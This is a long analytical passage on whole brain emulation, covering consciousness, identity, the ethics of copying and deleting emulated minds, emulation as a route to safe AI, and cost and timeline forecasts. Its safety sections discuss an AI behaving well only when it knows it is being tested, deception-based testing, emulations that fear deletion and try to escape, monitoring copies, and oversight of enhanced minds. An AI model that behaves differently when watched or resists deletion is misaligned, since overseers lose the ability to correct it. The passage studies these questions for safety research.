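On all of these views, the emulation would say that it was conscious, so this claim cannot show which view is right. Chalmers sees no point in trying his switch, because the patient is bound to report that nothing changed. He grants that this report would not be proof, but thinks it would be hard to dispute seriously. His critics can still dispute it, because they expect the same report. If an emulation denied any experience, its builders would first suspect a mistake in the model.

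An emulation's reports would still be better evidence of consciousness than a chatbot's. A language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could imitate the descriptions without having the feelings. An emulation would produce its reports by the same process as a person, so this concern wouldn't apply, but it would remain uncertain whether computer hardware can support consciousness.

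Researchers could use emulations to study which brain processes lead people to report an experience. In the letter experiment, they could check whether the emulation's visual areas hold the identities of all twelve letters, how long that information lasts, and how much of it reaches the areas that control speech. They could then degrade the information about the unreported letters and see whether the emulation still claimed to have seen a full grid. This would show whether the claim depends on detailed information or a vague impression, but not whether the emulation experienced the letters it didn't report.

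Researchers could also look for the markers proposed by theories of consciousness. Many global workspace theorists expect activity to spread widely across the brain when someone becomes aware of a stimulus, while others emphasise feedback within sensory areas. The wide spread and the local feedback often occur together in a living brain. In an emulation, researchers could block the spread, leave the feedback intact and see which reports changed. They could then try a mild, reversible version on human volunteers, whose consciousness is not in doubt. If the volunteers reported normal experiences without the proposed marker, that would count strongly against the theory.

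Integrated information is harder to test this way. Researchers can calculate Φ exactly only for very small systems, and a value estimated from the emulated wiring would apply to the original brain, not to the computer.

### Would it be the same person?

An emulation could be conscious without being the person whose brain was mapped, which matters because mapping destroys the brain. Chalmers's arguments are about what kind of experience a system has, and they don't show that the original person survives. He limits his switch to a small part of the brain because replacing half of it at once might create a new person.

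On one common view, people survive as long as their memories, character and intentions continue in the right way. An accurate emulation might meet that condition. On a biological view, a person is a living animal, so the scan kills the person and the emulation is someone new with the same memories.

Copies are a problem for the psychological view. If a company runs the same scan twice, both emulations remember the original's childhood, but they are two individuals who soon have different experiences, so they cannot both be identical to one person. Some philosophers reply that a person survives only if there is a single continuation. But then a patient's survival could depend on whether somebody in another country had started a second copy. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that people should care about whether someone continues their mental life, rather than about identity, and that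 having two such people need not be as bad as death.

No test could decide between these views, because the emulation would remember lying down for the scan and believe it had survived whichever view was right. Carboncopies lists a preserved "subjective sense of self" among its criteria for medical uses of emulation, and acknowledges that such criteria depend on assumptions about the philosophy of mind.

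Detail missing from an emulation could also affect whether the original person survives. Mandelbaum asks whether someone's particular kind of experience is part of who they are, though he notes that personalities change during ordinary lives too. A generic emulation built from many people's data has no single original, so the question of survival doesn't arise, but it could still be conscious.

Because it is uncertain whether an emulation would be conscious, different decisions call for different precautions. Researchers have reason to treat an emulation as if it might suffer. Someone considering a destructive scan has reason to worry that the resulting emulation might feel nothing or be somebody else, even if it assures friends and family in a familiar voice that all is well.

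### Animals, failed versions and copies

Anders Sandberg's 2014 article *Ethics of brain emulations* proposes that, as a precaution, researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, an emulated mouse would deserve at least as much care as a laboratory mouse. The rule is less demanding for today's fly models, since few countries regulate experiments on flies, but it would become more demanding as the models improved.

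Emulated animals could spare living ones from experiments, and Sandberg pointed out that modellers could block pain without a drug's side effects. However, researchers would first have to kill animals to map their brains and experiment on others to test the models. Copying could also multiply any suffering, because a laboratory that can restart an emulated mouse from a saved state needs only more computing time to repeat a painful trial ten thousand times.

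Early versions may be the most likely to suffer, because they will have faults. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to infants deliberately engineered with mental disabilities for research. An emulation might slowly deteriorate because its learning rules are slightly wrong, or be unable to form new memories because its weights are frozen. Faults could also damage its ability to report distress, so researchers would need to look for brain activity associated with pain as well as listen for complaints.

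Some scientists already simulate diseased brains. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) cites a supercomputer model of the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. Its developers remarked that virtual interventions have no limitations, unlike those on human subjects. Such models are probably far too simple to feel anything, but the same attitude would be dangerous with a detailed emulation. One researcher who ties consciousness to being alive told Nautilus that simulating a brain on present computers is not the same as creating a conscious system, but admitted that this might be wrong.

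A volunteer can consent to a scan, and an emulation of that volunteer would remember consenting. But it would wake in circumstances the volunteer had only imagined, and might reasonably want to withdraw. Each copy might choose differently. Whether deleting a copy amounts to killing depends partly on one's view of identity. If each copy is a separate person, deleting it ends a life. But if people care only about the continuation of their mental life, deleting a copy made an hour ago may destroy little more than an hour's memories, provided another copy survives.

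### When safety testing harms the system

Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that treating an emulation well can conflict with aligning its aims with human values. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging scans of thousands of volunteers. She is incoherent at first. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or in psychosis, and she needs about another million years before she can think clearly.

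The company's engineers then test her by tricking her into thinking she has escaped and watching what she does. They erase her memory and adjust her brain if they dislike the result. They also make her afraid of thoughts they don't want her to have, and put her through bereavement to check that her values hold. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment: wrongful creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement.

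The conflict is hard to avoid because testing Emma requires deceiving her. She might behave well only when she knows she is being tested, just as a prisoner might behave well to win release. To find out what she would do when free, the company has to make her believe she is free. Her later consent would not solve the problem if the company had shaped her mind until she agreed.

Bradley and Saad reject two justifications the company might offer. The first is that it is defending humanity, but they reply that it created the danger knowingly and destroyed many early versions of Emma that threatened nobody. The second is that it could give Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. They answer that a past favour does not excuse a punch in the nose, and that making a later copy happy does not compensate an earlier one that suffered and was deleted. They also doubt that companies would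 pay for such compensation, since most buyers of meat don't pay extra for animals to live well.

The scenario would require far more hardware than exists today. One stage of testing gives Emma about ten million years of experience in just under two calendar years. That would take about a million copies running at once at five times human speed. At the memo's estimate of 20,000 H100s per copy, they would need 20 billion chips, about 500 times the world's forecast supply at the end of 2026. But the moral argument doesn't depend on these numbers, and Bradley and Saad don't present Emma's case as typical. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

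An accurate emulation of one willing adult could avoid some of Emma's suffering because it would start with a coherent mind and ordinary human values. Its operators would still have to decide whether to tell it when they were testing it and whether to let it leave if it asked.

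## Could emulated brains be a safer route to advanced AI?

Emulated brains could be a safer route if an emulation of a trustworthy person kept that person's motives, and if its operators could keep those motives stable while copying it, speeding it up or altering it. Supporters want to run many copies of trusted researchers, enhance one person's emulation until it is superhuman, or study an emulation to learn what people value. Other researchers would skip the emulation and copy only the parts of the brain that make people care about each other.

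### Starting from a person

Developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, have to give it acceptable aims. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, says they need both a way to give a machine any chosen set of values and a statement of human values precise enough for the machine to use. Nobody knows how to define fairness or happiness that precisely. Developers would not have to if they had an accurate emulation of a decent person, because the scan would capture whatever in her brain makes her care about fairness.

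Eth also thinks emulations would be easier to screen, since psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. He expects a bad emulation to do less damage than a bad AI of another design, since none of the seven billion human-level minds alive when he wrote had taken over the world. The brain's messy design would also slow down anyone trying to make an emulation much smarter.

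The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours adds that emulation should arrive with some warning. Researchers will very probably emulate simple animals such as worms before they emulate people, which would give society time to prepare.

The warning may be less clear than this suggests. Models of the fly are already ahead of models of the worm, so animals are not being modeled successfully in order of size. In the discussion of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, even says he thinks a human would be easier to emulate than a worm in some ways. A working mouse emulation would be a better warning. On Schons's optimistic forecast, it would come about a decade before a human emulation.

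Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, was less convinced of the safety case. In chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 27* summarises for a reading group, he considers three supposed advantages and finds a weakness in each:

- **People understand how human minds perform.** They know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand.
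- **Emulations would inherit human values.** This might take a more accurate copy than one that is merely good enough to do useful work. Humans are also often not very nice.
- **The rise to superhuman intelligence might be slower.** It is not clear why it would be. A slower rise would give people more time to respond, but it would also make it likelier that several rival powers end up competing, which Bostrom thinks is bad.

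The point about accuracy is the most worrying for supporters, because profitable emulations could arrive before trustworthy ones. A company could sell a copy of a programmer that writes excellent code but has lost some of the original's compassion, and its customers might not notice.

### Would the motives carry over?

Even a perfect emulation of a human brain would have human flaws. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in their roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, that people wage war, favour their own families and groups, and fall for manipulation. They doubt that emulating an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would solve this, because someone would still have to decide whose values count as exemplary, and would not know how that person would behave as software.

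An imperfect copy might have different motives from the original. Eth argues that small mistakes in an emulation may be tolerable because the brain is resilient to small disturbances. The memo that estimated 20,000 chips per emulation gives evidence for and against this. Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. But common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think.

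This evidence suggests that the brain's abilities are more robust than its character, which is bad for safety. Builders would notice at once if a faulty emulation could not talk or reason, but they could easily miss a fault that left it reasoning well and caring slightly less about other people, especially if the fault came from wrong learning rules and took months to appear.

Even an emulation that began as an accurate copy would have to live in conditions that no human has experienced. An adult brain has spent decades learning to control one body, and Byrnes notes that it may be poorly adapted to a new body and surroundings, though he also points out that people adapt to quadriplegia. Running faster than human speed would also isolate an emulation from people outside. At five times human speed, an hour's wait for a reply would feel like five hours. At a thousand times, a reply that took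 five minutes to write would seem to take about three and a half days.

Copying would also remove some of the restraints on human conduct. A tyrant needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, while an emulation with enough hardware could fill those posts with copies of itself. Wiley (2019) reports in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* that Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, asked at a workshop whether a single badly motivated person, once uploaded, might gain power over everybody else. A volunteer's good record in ordinary life is limited evidence of how she would behave as an emulation, because she has never had the chance to gain that kind of power.

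### Copying trusted researchers

Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, developed the best-known plan with her colleague Carl Shulman. Her *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* describes several groups racing to build AGI, each tempted to neglect safety for speed. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in developing the nuclear bomb. If one group reached emulation first with a similar lead and ran its researchers as emulations at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to make AGI safe before anyone caught up.

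The group could save an emulated researcher when she was most productive and restart her from that point whenever she tired. It could test her repeatedly from the same starting state, then give her copies narrow roles in an organisation designed to catch mistakes. Salamon compares this to a panopticon, a prison in which guards can watch every inmate, and says moral objections might rule it out. She thinks emulations would help even without such control. They might live indefinitely, which could make them more careful about the distant future. They would also speed up as computers did, so the AI programs they experimented with would not seem to them to get faster.

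Eth makes the best argument for the plan. Society could choose to emulate unusually able and ethical people, and he expects it to do so while the technology is new and publicly debated. If a team of these emulations could not build safe AGI, ordinary researchers would be even less likely to succeed.

But the plan depends heavily on speed. At the memo's limit of about five times human speed, an emulation could do 20 years of thinking during a four-year lead, rather than the 4,000 years that a thousandfold speedup would allow. The memo's limit also means that if 1% of the world's AI chips ran 20 emulations, they would do 400 researcher-years of work in those four years, as much as a hundred living researchers. Supporters can reply that later emulations might use simpler models and run much faster, but each simplification could lose something that affects the researcher's motives, and nobody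 knows which details are safe to leave out.

Restarting copies also interferes with research. If operators restart a copy every morning, it keeps the values it was tested for but forgets the previous day's work and has to relearn it from notes. A copy that runs for 20 years can master a hard problem, but may become a different kind of person by the end. Operators could compromise by saving a new starting point every few months and repeating the tests, but this would protect the project only as well as the tests detect changes in values.

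Salamon calls emulation an unstable state, because emulated researchers could design other kinds of AGI faster than living ones can. The extra time helps only if they use it to make that AGI safe. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom expects the transition from emulation to other AGI to be less explosive than a direct jump to AGI, and control to be easier when the controllers are closer to the AI in ability. He is still unsure whether going through two transitions would be safer overall, but Eth thinks it would be.

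Byrnes's essay also mentions that governments might find it easier to ban other kinds of AGI if emulations could do the work people wanted AGI for. Emulations would have to be cheap for this to work, but on present estimates they would not be.

### Which copies would survive?

Operators who can copy and delete emulations will keep some and discard others. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that this selection would favour emulations that accept their own deletion.

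Suppose a company saves a programmer's emulation on her most alert morning. For each short job, it starts a fresh copy and deletes it an hour later. Shulman thinks this might multiply her output severalfold. The company could also train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and use it as the starting point for the next round. An emulation that feared deletion would try to escape, so the company gets the full benefit only from emulations that don't mind being deleted. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

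He then argues that as long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, somebody will make another, until competition pushes wages down to the price of the hardware. A lineage that is even slightly more productive can then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that refuse deletion can no longer pay for the hardware they run on. A country could ban the practice, but it might then fall behind others whose economies were doubling every few weeks.

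Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines an attack that would completely destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies and might think the attack worthwhile.

One suitable volunteer could be enough, because whoever agreed could be copied many times. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He acknowledges that believing this is not the same as being willing to die for a copy that already exists.

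Shulman doesn't think superorganisms would necessarily have bad aims. Two countries that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of emulated inspectors, then return each inspector to an earlier saved state so that none took military secrets home. Billions of identical officials could protect a democratic constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. He recommends selecting, testing and educating the first emulations for benevolence, because they would shape what came after.

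Eth describes a similar tension in the emulation-run economy of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson expects market forces to select emulations that are smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people, and there is weaker evidence that they would be more trustworthy. These traits would help them build AGI safely. But their economy would be much more competitive than ours, so companies might treat safety measures as a luxury.

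By current estimates, an hour of an emulation's work would cost at least $8,000, so the market pressure Shulman describes would not begin until costs fell a long way. But selection can also happen within a single project, without a market. A laboratory that always restarts its most productive copy is selecting for productivity and may unintentionally lose other traits. The abstract of Shulman's January 2010 Oxford seminar applies the argument to any software that can replace human workers. Selection is therefore no reason to prefer other kinds of AI, but it suggests that an emulation's human origins would not protect its values for long.

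### Enhancing an emulation step by step

Developers could try to turn an emulated researcher into a safe superhuman AI, instead of asking emulated researchers to design one. They would save a copy of the emulation, make a small change, test the result, and then either keep the change or restore the saved copy. The change might imitate a drug, a gene variant or surgery. Shulman expects most of these experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but some might make it more capable.

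This route is attractive because an emulated person could help supervise her own enhancement. Eth expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into people they don't want to be. He suggests that a well-coordinated group of emulations from different cultures could come to resemble AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideal of an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

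The risk of error adds up with each change. If each change has a 99% chance of leaving the emulation's values intact, the chance that they are all still intact after a hundred independent changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If testers catch and undo nine out of ten harmful changes, that chance rises to about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the plan depends on the tests.

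Testers can measure intelligence by setting problems with known answers, but they have no comparable test for compassion, which matters more for safety. Developers could raise an emulation's intelligence without understanding how it works, by varying thousands of copies and keeping the ones that score best, but this process would do nothing to preserve the original's values. Salamon warns that edited brains could become "inhuman fast". At the Carboncopies workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested that emulations might gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity.

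Developers could keep an unmodified copy of the original person to judge the enhanced version. She would notice crude changes, such as new cruelty towards subordinates. But the more the enhanced version's abilities exceeded hers, the less she could tell whether an unfamiliar decision showed better judgement or worse values. A chain of judges, each slightly less enhanced than the one it assesses, would narrow the gap in ability, but an error that one judge missed could affect all the later ones.

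Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who also spoke at the workshop, thinks emulation is a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineers should design such a system from the start. The designers of an engineered AI at least choose its parts. Eth would answer that slow, awkward improvement is an advantage, because people would have more time to stop an emulation that was going wrong.

### An emulation as an example of human values

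A less ambitious plan is to leave the emulation unmodified and study it as a working example of how a person values things. Researchers could put it in a moral dilemma, restore its saved state and repeat the dilemma with one detail changed. Unlike a living volunteer, the emulation would not remember its last answer and try to be consistent with it. Researchers could test whether its verdict depended on its mood or the order of the arguments, and trace which processes led to that verdict.

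An AI could also use emulations to learn what people want. Eth points out that developers already hope to teach AI human values by letting it observe people and giving it feedback, and that fast emulations could provide much more behavior to observe and much more feedback. A reviewer of Byrnes's essay suggests that an AI might infer human values by studying an emulation directly, which could work even if the emulation ran too slowly to be useful for anything else.

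Critics doubt that learning about human values requires an emulation. Language models have learned a great deal about human moral reasoning from human writing, and researchers can interview living people. One emulation would represent only one person's values, and each additional person would need another scan that destroys the brain. The most interesting use would be to see what someone came to believe after decades of reflection, but it would also be the least reliable, because errors in the emulation's learning rules would build up over that time.

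The best reply is that a language model, like the diary model, may fail in situations nobody has written about, and advanced AI is likely to create such situations. An accurate emulation would respond to a new situation as the person it was copied from might have. Researchers would still have to decide whether to trust its first reaction, its view after a year of thought, or its view after talking to someone who disagreed.

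### Reading an emulation and reading a language model

80,000 Hours suggests that emulations might be easier to interpret than other human-level AI, because people have so much experience understanding human intelligence. That experience comes mostly from judging people from the outside, by what they say and do, and it would carry over to an emulation that behaved normally. But it does not always protect people from being deceived, and psychiatrists developed their tests for patients who have bodies and live at ordinary speed.

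Emulations have no clear advantage over language models in how easily researchers could inspect them. Researchers would have complete access to an emulation's workings, which they don't have with a living person, but they already have it with any language model whose files they hold. An emulation would also be far larger. By the memo's estimates, it would need more than a thousand times as many chips as one copy of a leading language model, which runs on 8 to 16.

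Emulations would have one real benefit in that neuroscientists already have names for some of what they would find. They know roughly which brain regions are active when someone is afraid or in pain, and could look for the same activity in an emulation. Researchers studying a language model have to discover what each pattern represents, and it may not match any human concept. But these researchers have been practising on real language models for years, can change how the next model is trained, and may have much better methods by the time anyone emulates a person. Mineault and colleagues hope those methods could eventually help people understand and steer detailed brain models too, although they call this speculative.

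### Borrowing from the brain without copying one

Neuroscience might make AI safer long before anyone can emulate a human brain. The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues assesses eight ways it might do so, and sorts most of them by three problems that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out in 2018. These are robustness (responding safely to unexpected inputs), specification (getting an AI to do what its developers meant, even if they expressed it badly) and assurance (checking that the AI works as intended).

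| Proposal | What it is meant to improve |
|---|---|
| Work out why animal senses are hard to fool, and build the same features into AI | Robustness |
| Train models on brain activity and behaviour, and give them virtual bodies | Simulates a whole mind |
| Build detailed brain models from wiring and activity | Simulates a whole mind |
| Scale up existing models of human reasoning | Simulates a mind; assurance |
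| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness |
| Train AI through stages modelled on evolution | Specification |
| Infer what the brain is trying to optimise | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods to study the inside of AI | Assurance |

Mineault and colleagues think detailed whole-brain models are many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently. They prefer to copy selected strengths, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, without the bias and aggression. They also favour methods that improve safety without making AI much more capable. Some have a professional interest in the outcome. Andrew Payne, for example, works at E11 Bio, which develops brain-mapping technology.

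Fine-tuning an AI on brain data is one of the easier ideas to test. Developers record the brain activity of people looking at pictures, for example, and then adjust the AI so that pictures that produce similar activity in people also produce similar activity in the AI. They hope the AI will then handle unfamiliar cases more as a person would.

Recent experiments support some of the technical steps. Wang and colleagues' digital twins show that a network can learn something general from brain data, and Jin and colleagues showed that a network laid out like a fly's brain can learn to control a body. But these teams measured how well their networks predicted neurons' activity or moved a body, not safety. To show a gain in safety, someone would have to train two otherwise identical AI systems, one with brain data and one without, and find that the first was harder to fool or followed its developers'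 intentions better.

Byrnes wants to base an AI's motives on those of the human brain. According to a session summary from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes research on future technologies, he thinks about 96% of the brain consists of large-scale learning systems, including the cortex and cerebellum. Much of the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, calculates the rewards that train these systems, among other functions. It makes food rewarding to a hungry person, and he thinks it also contains the circuits behind compassion, the wish for approval and other social instincts.

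He therefore wants neuroscientists to work out the hypothalamus and brainstem first, and the cortex as long afterwards as possible. If they worked out the cortex first, developers could build powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it compassionate, even if they wanted to. He says the field is going the wrong way, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning systems. They ask how a reward changes what the brain has learned, rather than his question of how the brain decides what is rewarding.

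Connectomes could help more with understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem than with understanding the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly shows what one individual has learned, and only indirectly how the cortex learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, so a map shows much more directly what each might do, though researchers would still need experiments to confirm it. They already know a lot about the circuits for hunger, because those matter for treating obesity.

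Marblestone and Payne, two of the roadmap's fifteen contributors, reach a similar conclusion in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They complain that the pieces of brain mapped so far do not include the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers now train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne argue that this changes how a model behaves but seems to leave its internal drives untouched. Their worry is reasonable, but a better reward would not automatically remove it, because a system trained on it could also learn to behave well without caring.

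Social instincts are also hard to specify. A newborn's brainstem cannot contain the idea of a sad friend, because the child has yet to learn what a friend is. The cortex learns that idea later and stores it in a pattern of activity that differs from person to person, yet the innate circuits somehow respond to the right pattern. Byrnes gives examples of how this might work in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of a series on brain-like AGI, but says they only illustrate what researchers should look for. According to an automated summary of *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he now prioritizes designing reward functions as well as reverse-engineering the instincts.

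Even with a correct account of human instincts, designers would have to choose which ones to copy. Seeing someone suffer can produce sympathy or spite, depending on who is suffering. It is also unclear whether human-like instincts would make a superhuman AI kind to people, who might seem very slow and simple to it. Few humans feel anything for microbes, but dogs can be friendly to people and goats, which are not much like dogs. This approach still has an advantage over emulation, because designers who understood the circuits could include sympathy and omit spite.

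Eth expects AI to get less safe at first as it becomes more like a human brain, because brain-like systems are messier and harder to align. He expects it to get safer only when the copy is close enough to include human values. He draws this as a J-shaped curve, with AI built from some of the brain's principles near the bottom. The curve illustrates his argument and isn't based on measurements, and it treats likeness to the brain as a single quantity. An AI with the brain's learning methods but none of its social motives might be as brain-like as one with only the social motives, and much more dangerous. This is why Byrnes cares so much about which is discovered first, and why some critics oppose research that could reveal the learning methods before the social motives.

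His plan also assumes that future AI will learn from rewards much as a brain does. In 2023 he expected language models to plateau before they could transform the world. They have improved greatly since then. If AGI comes from them, researchers will need to find out whether brain-like social rewards have the intended effect on a system that learned mostly from text.

Researchers would at least have much less tissue to map than in a whole human brain. If the 96% figure refers to volume, the remaining 4% is about 48,000 mm³, or roughly a hundred mouse brains, compared with 2,400 for the whole brain. Researchers could begin with the mouse, but they would eventually need human tissue if, as Byrnes suspects, people's social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

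## Why do many who work on AI risk rank emulation below other approaches?

The usual reasons are that emulation will probably arrive too late to affect the first AGI, that emulations would cost far more than the AI they would compete with, and that research towards them might make AI more dangerous. The first two reasons are much weaker if AGI is decades away. The evidence for the low ranking is a careers guide and a handful of essays, not a survey, so it is hard to say how common the ranking is.

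### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good it thinks readers could do by working on them. It labels whole brain emulation "sometimes recommended". It would like more people to work on the subject, but thinks they might do even more good on one of its top priorities. In 2022 it labeled emulation a "potential highest priority area", according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page.

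In the profile, which Benjamin Hilton wrote in September 2022, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that research on how to govern emulation could be important. Emulations could make the economy grow very fast, and because they would not age or die, they could keep one set of values, or one dictatorship, in place for a very long time. But 80,000 Hours is not sure that speeding up the technology would be good at all.

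It thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable if two conditions both hold:

- We are pessimistic about existential risks (threats of human extinction or permanent collapse) from other forms of AI.
- Research on emulation makes it substantially more likely that emulation arrives before those other forms.

Many people who work on AI risk accept the first condition but doubt the second. If AGI arrives in 2030, research that moves emulation from 2055 to 2050 does not meet the second condition, however dangerous AGI turns out to be.

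### Emulation dates and AI dates

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an AI company will reach a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its forecasts slightly further.

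Other people expect AGI later. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) puts it within 20 years and probably within five to ten. In 2017 Eth wrote that common estimates ranged across the whole 21st century.

The table compares these dates with two forecasts for human emulation given earlier: Schons's late 2040s (taken here as 2048) and Sandberg's median of 2059.

| AI forecast | Milestone | Date | Emulation in 2048 | Emulation in 2059 |
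|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | About 20 years later | About 30 years later |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | About 18 years later | About 29 years later |
| The memo's author, probable range | AGI | 2031–2036 | 12–17 years later | 23–28 years later |
| The memo's author, outer limit | AGI | 2046 | 2 years later | 13 years later |

The AI forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. An AI could replace software engineers before it matched people across nearly all cognitive work.

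If AGI arrives within ten years, emulation will almost certainly come second, and the memo's author thinks everyone who has considered the question agrees. If AGI takes 20 years, his outer limit, this is less certain, because Schons's date for emulation is only two years later. If AGI took until 2060, well within the range Eth described, emulation would arrive first on both forecasts, though only just on Sandberg's.

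Even forecasts of slow AI progress don't make emulation likely to come first. Schons called his date optimistic and said a human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. If AI improves slowly, it will also do less to speed up neuroscience, so emulation would probably be delayed too.

### Would a slowdown give emulation time?

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a mix of treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI considerably, though not forever. But a two-year delay would close only about a tenth of the gap between Kokotajlo's date and a human emulation in 2048.

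A short slowdown would be more useful if it came late. Once a superintelligent AI can do the proofreading and design the experiments, the earlier estimate suggests that the remaining physical work might take 7 to 20 months. A two-year pause at that point could be long enough to finish that work.

But that estimate assumes an AI far more capable than any human researcher, and people would want a pause because they did not trust such a system. If they allowed only weaker AI to work on emulation, the work would take longer, perhaps much longer. If today's laboratories had to finish without help from AI, the pause would have to last decades.

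### What an hour of thought would cost

The memo compares the cost of an emulation with the cost of getting the same thinking done in other ways. With hardware at $40,000 an hour and a speed of one to five times that of a human, an emulation would cost $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of human-equivalent work.

| Alternative | Its cost | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A senior professional | $200 an hour | The emulation costs 40–200 times as much |
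| A leading AI model writing a 2,000-word memo | A few cents | The emulation costs about a million times as much |
| Copies of a leading AI model on the same chips | 8–16 chips each | One emulation takes the place of 1,250–2,500 copies |

The figure of a million comes from the prices AI companies charge for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10–30 per million tokens. An emulation working at human speed for three hours would cost $120,000.

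This comparison is the least fair of the three. A company that sells tokens spreads each chip's cost over many customers at once, while an emulation would use all its chips alone. The price of a few cents also covers only the finished text. If the model wrote a hundred times as many tokens in notes and drafts, the price would be $3 to $9, and the ratio would fall to the tens of thousands. It would fall further if the emulation ran at five times human speed.

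The comparison with a professional is also uneven, because it sets a wage against the cost of hardware alone, without counting the scanning of the brain or the building of the model. On the other hand, supporters want to copy a particular trusted researcher who is already working full time, and $200 only buys an hour from someone else with similar skills.

Counting how many copies of an AI model could run on the chips one emulation needs avoids the problem of prices, but it doesn't measure how much useful work each copy does. Future models may also be larger. If each copy needed 100 chips, one emulation would use as many chips as 200 copies. Even then, the AI would have to be very bad at the work for the emulation to do more useful work than those copies.

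The author doesn't expect emulations ever to catch up, because even a compressed emulation would keep some of the brain's inefficiency, such as the processing it devotes to controlling a body. He concludes that emulations can be worthwhile only for jobs that need an actual human mind. Some people might want emulations as overseers because the public would trust them more than an AI, but he points out that living people with AI tools could do that job for far less.

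All these figures use 2026 prices, which is reasonable if AGI arrives soon and emulation follows within a year or two, but less so if emulation arrives in the late 2040s. If hardware costs halved every two and a half years, they would fall 256-fold in 20 years, and an hour of emulation would cost about $160, less than an hour of the professional's time. AI would get cheaper too, so emulations would still cost more than equally capable AI. If AGI still didn't exist, or governments had banned it, emulations would only have to compete with people. The argument from cost therefore depends on the same forecasts as the argument from timing.

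### What would it be worth to arrive sooner?

The author thinks emulation research is most likely to be useful if governments agree on a global moratorium on advanced AI, because emulations might then arrive in time to help. He models this case to estimate what spending $100 million before AGI would achieve.

In the model, the moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing each month. Emulations take T months to build once it begins, and the earlier spending brings them forward by Δ months. The money makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses in those Δ months, after the emulations would arrive with the money but before they would arrive without it. When Δ is small, the chance of this is about

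V = hΔ·e^(−hT)

If h is very small, the moratorium will probably last long enough either way. If h is large, it will probably collapse before any emulation is ready. V is highest in between, when h = 1/T, so that the moratorium is expected to last exactly as long as the building work. Putting this value of h into the formula gives

V = Δ/(eT)

where e is about 2.718. The author takes T as 12 months and Δ as 0.3 months, or about nine days. The best case is then 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9%. Other expected lengths give lower values:

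| Expected length of moratorium | Chance that the extra nine days matter |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 0.7% |
| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 24 months | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

Since nobody can choose the length, the author uses 0.3%. He multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that world politics would allow a moratorium, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if emulations arrive in time. Spending $100 million would therefore reduce existential risk by an expected 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or three in a million.

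Any expected length of the moratorium from six months to two years gives nearly the same result. The three figures of 10% matter far more, and all of them are guesses. A supporter who put the chance that emulations are useful at 50% and the chance of a moratorium at 30% would get an answer 15 times as high from the same formula.

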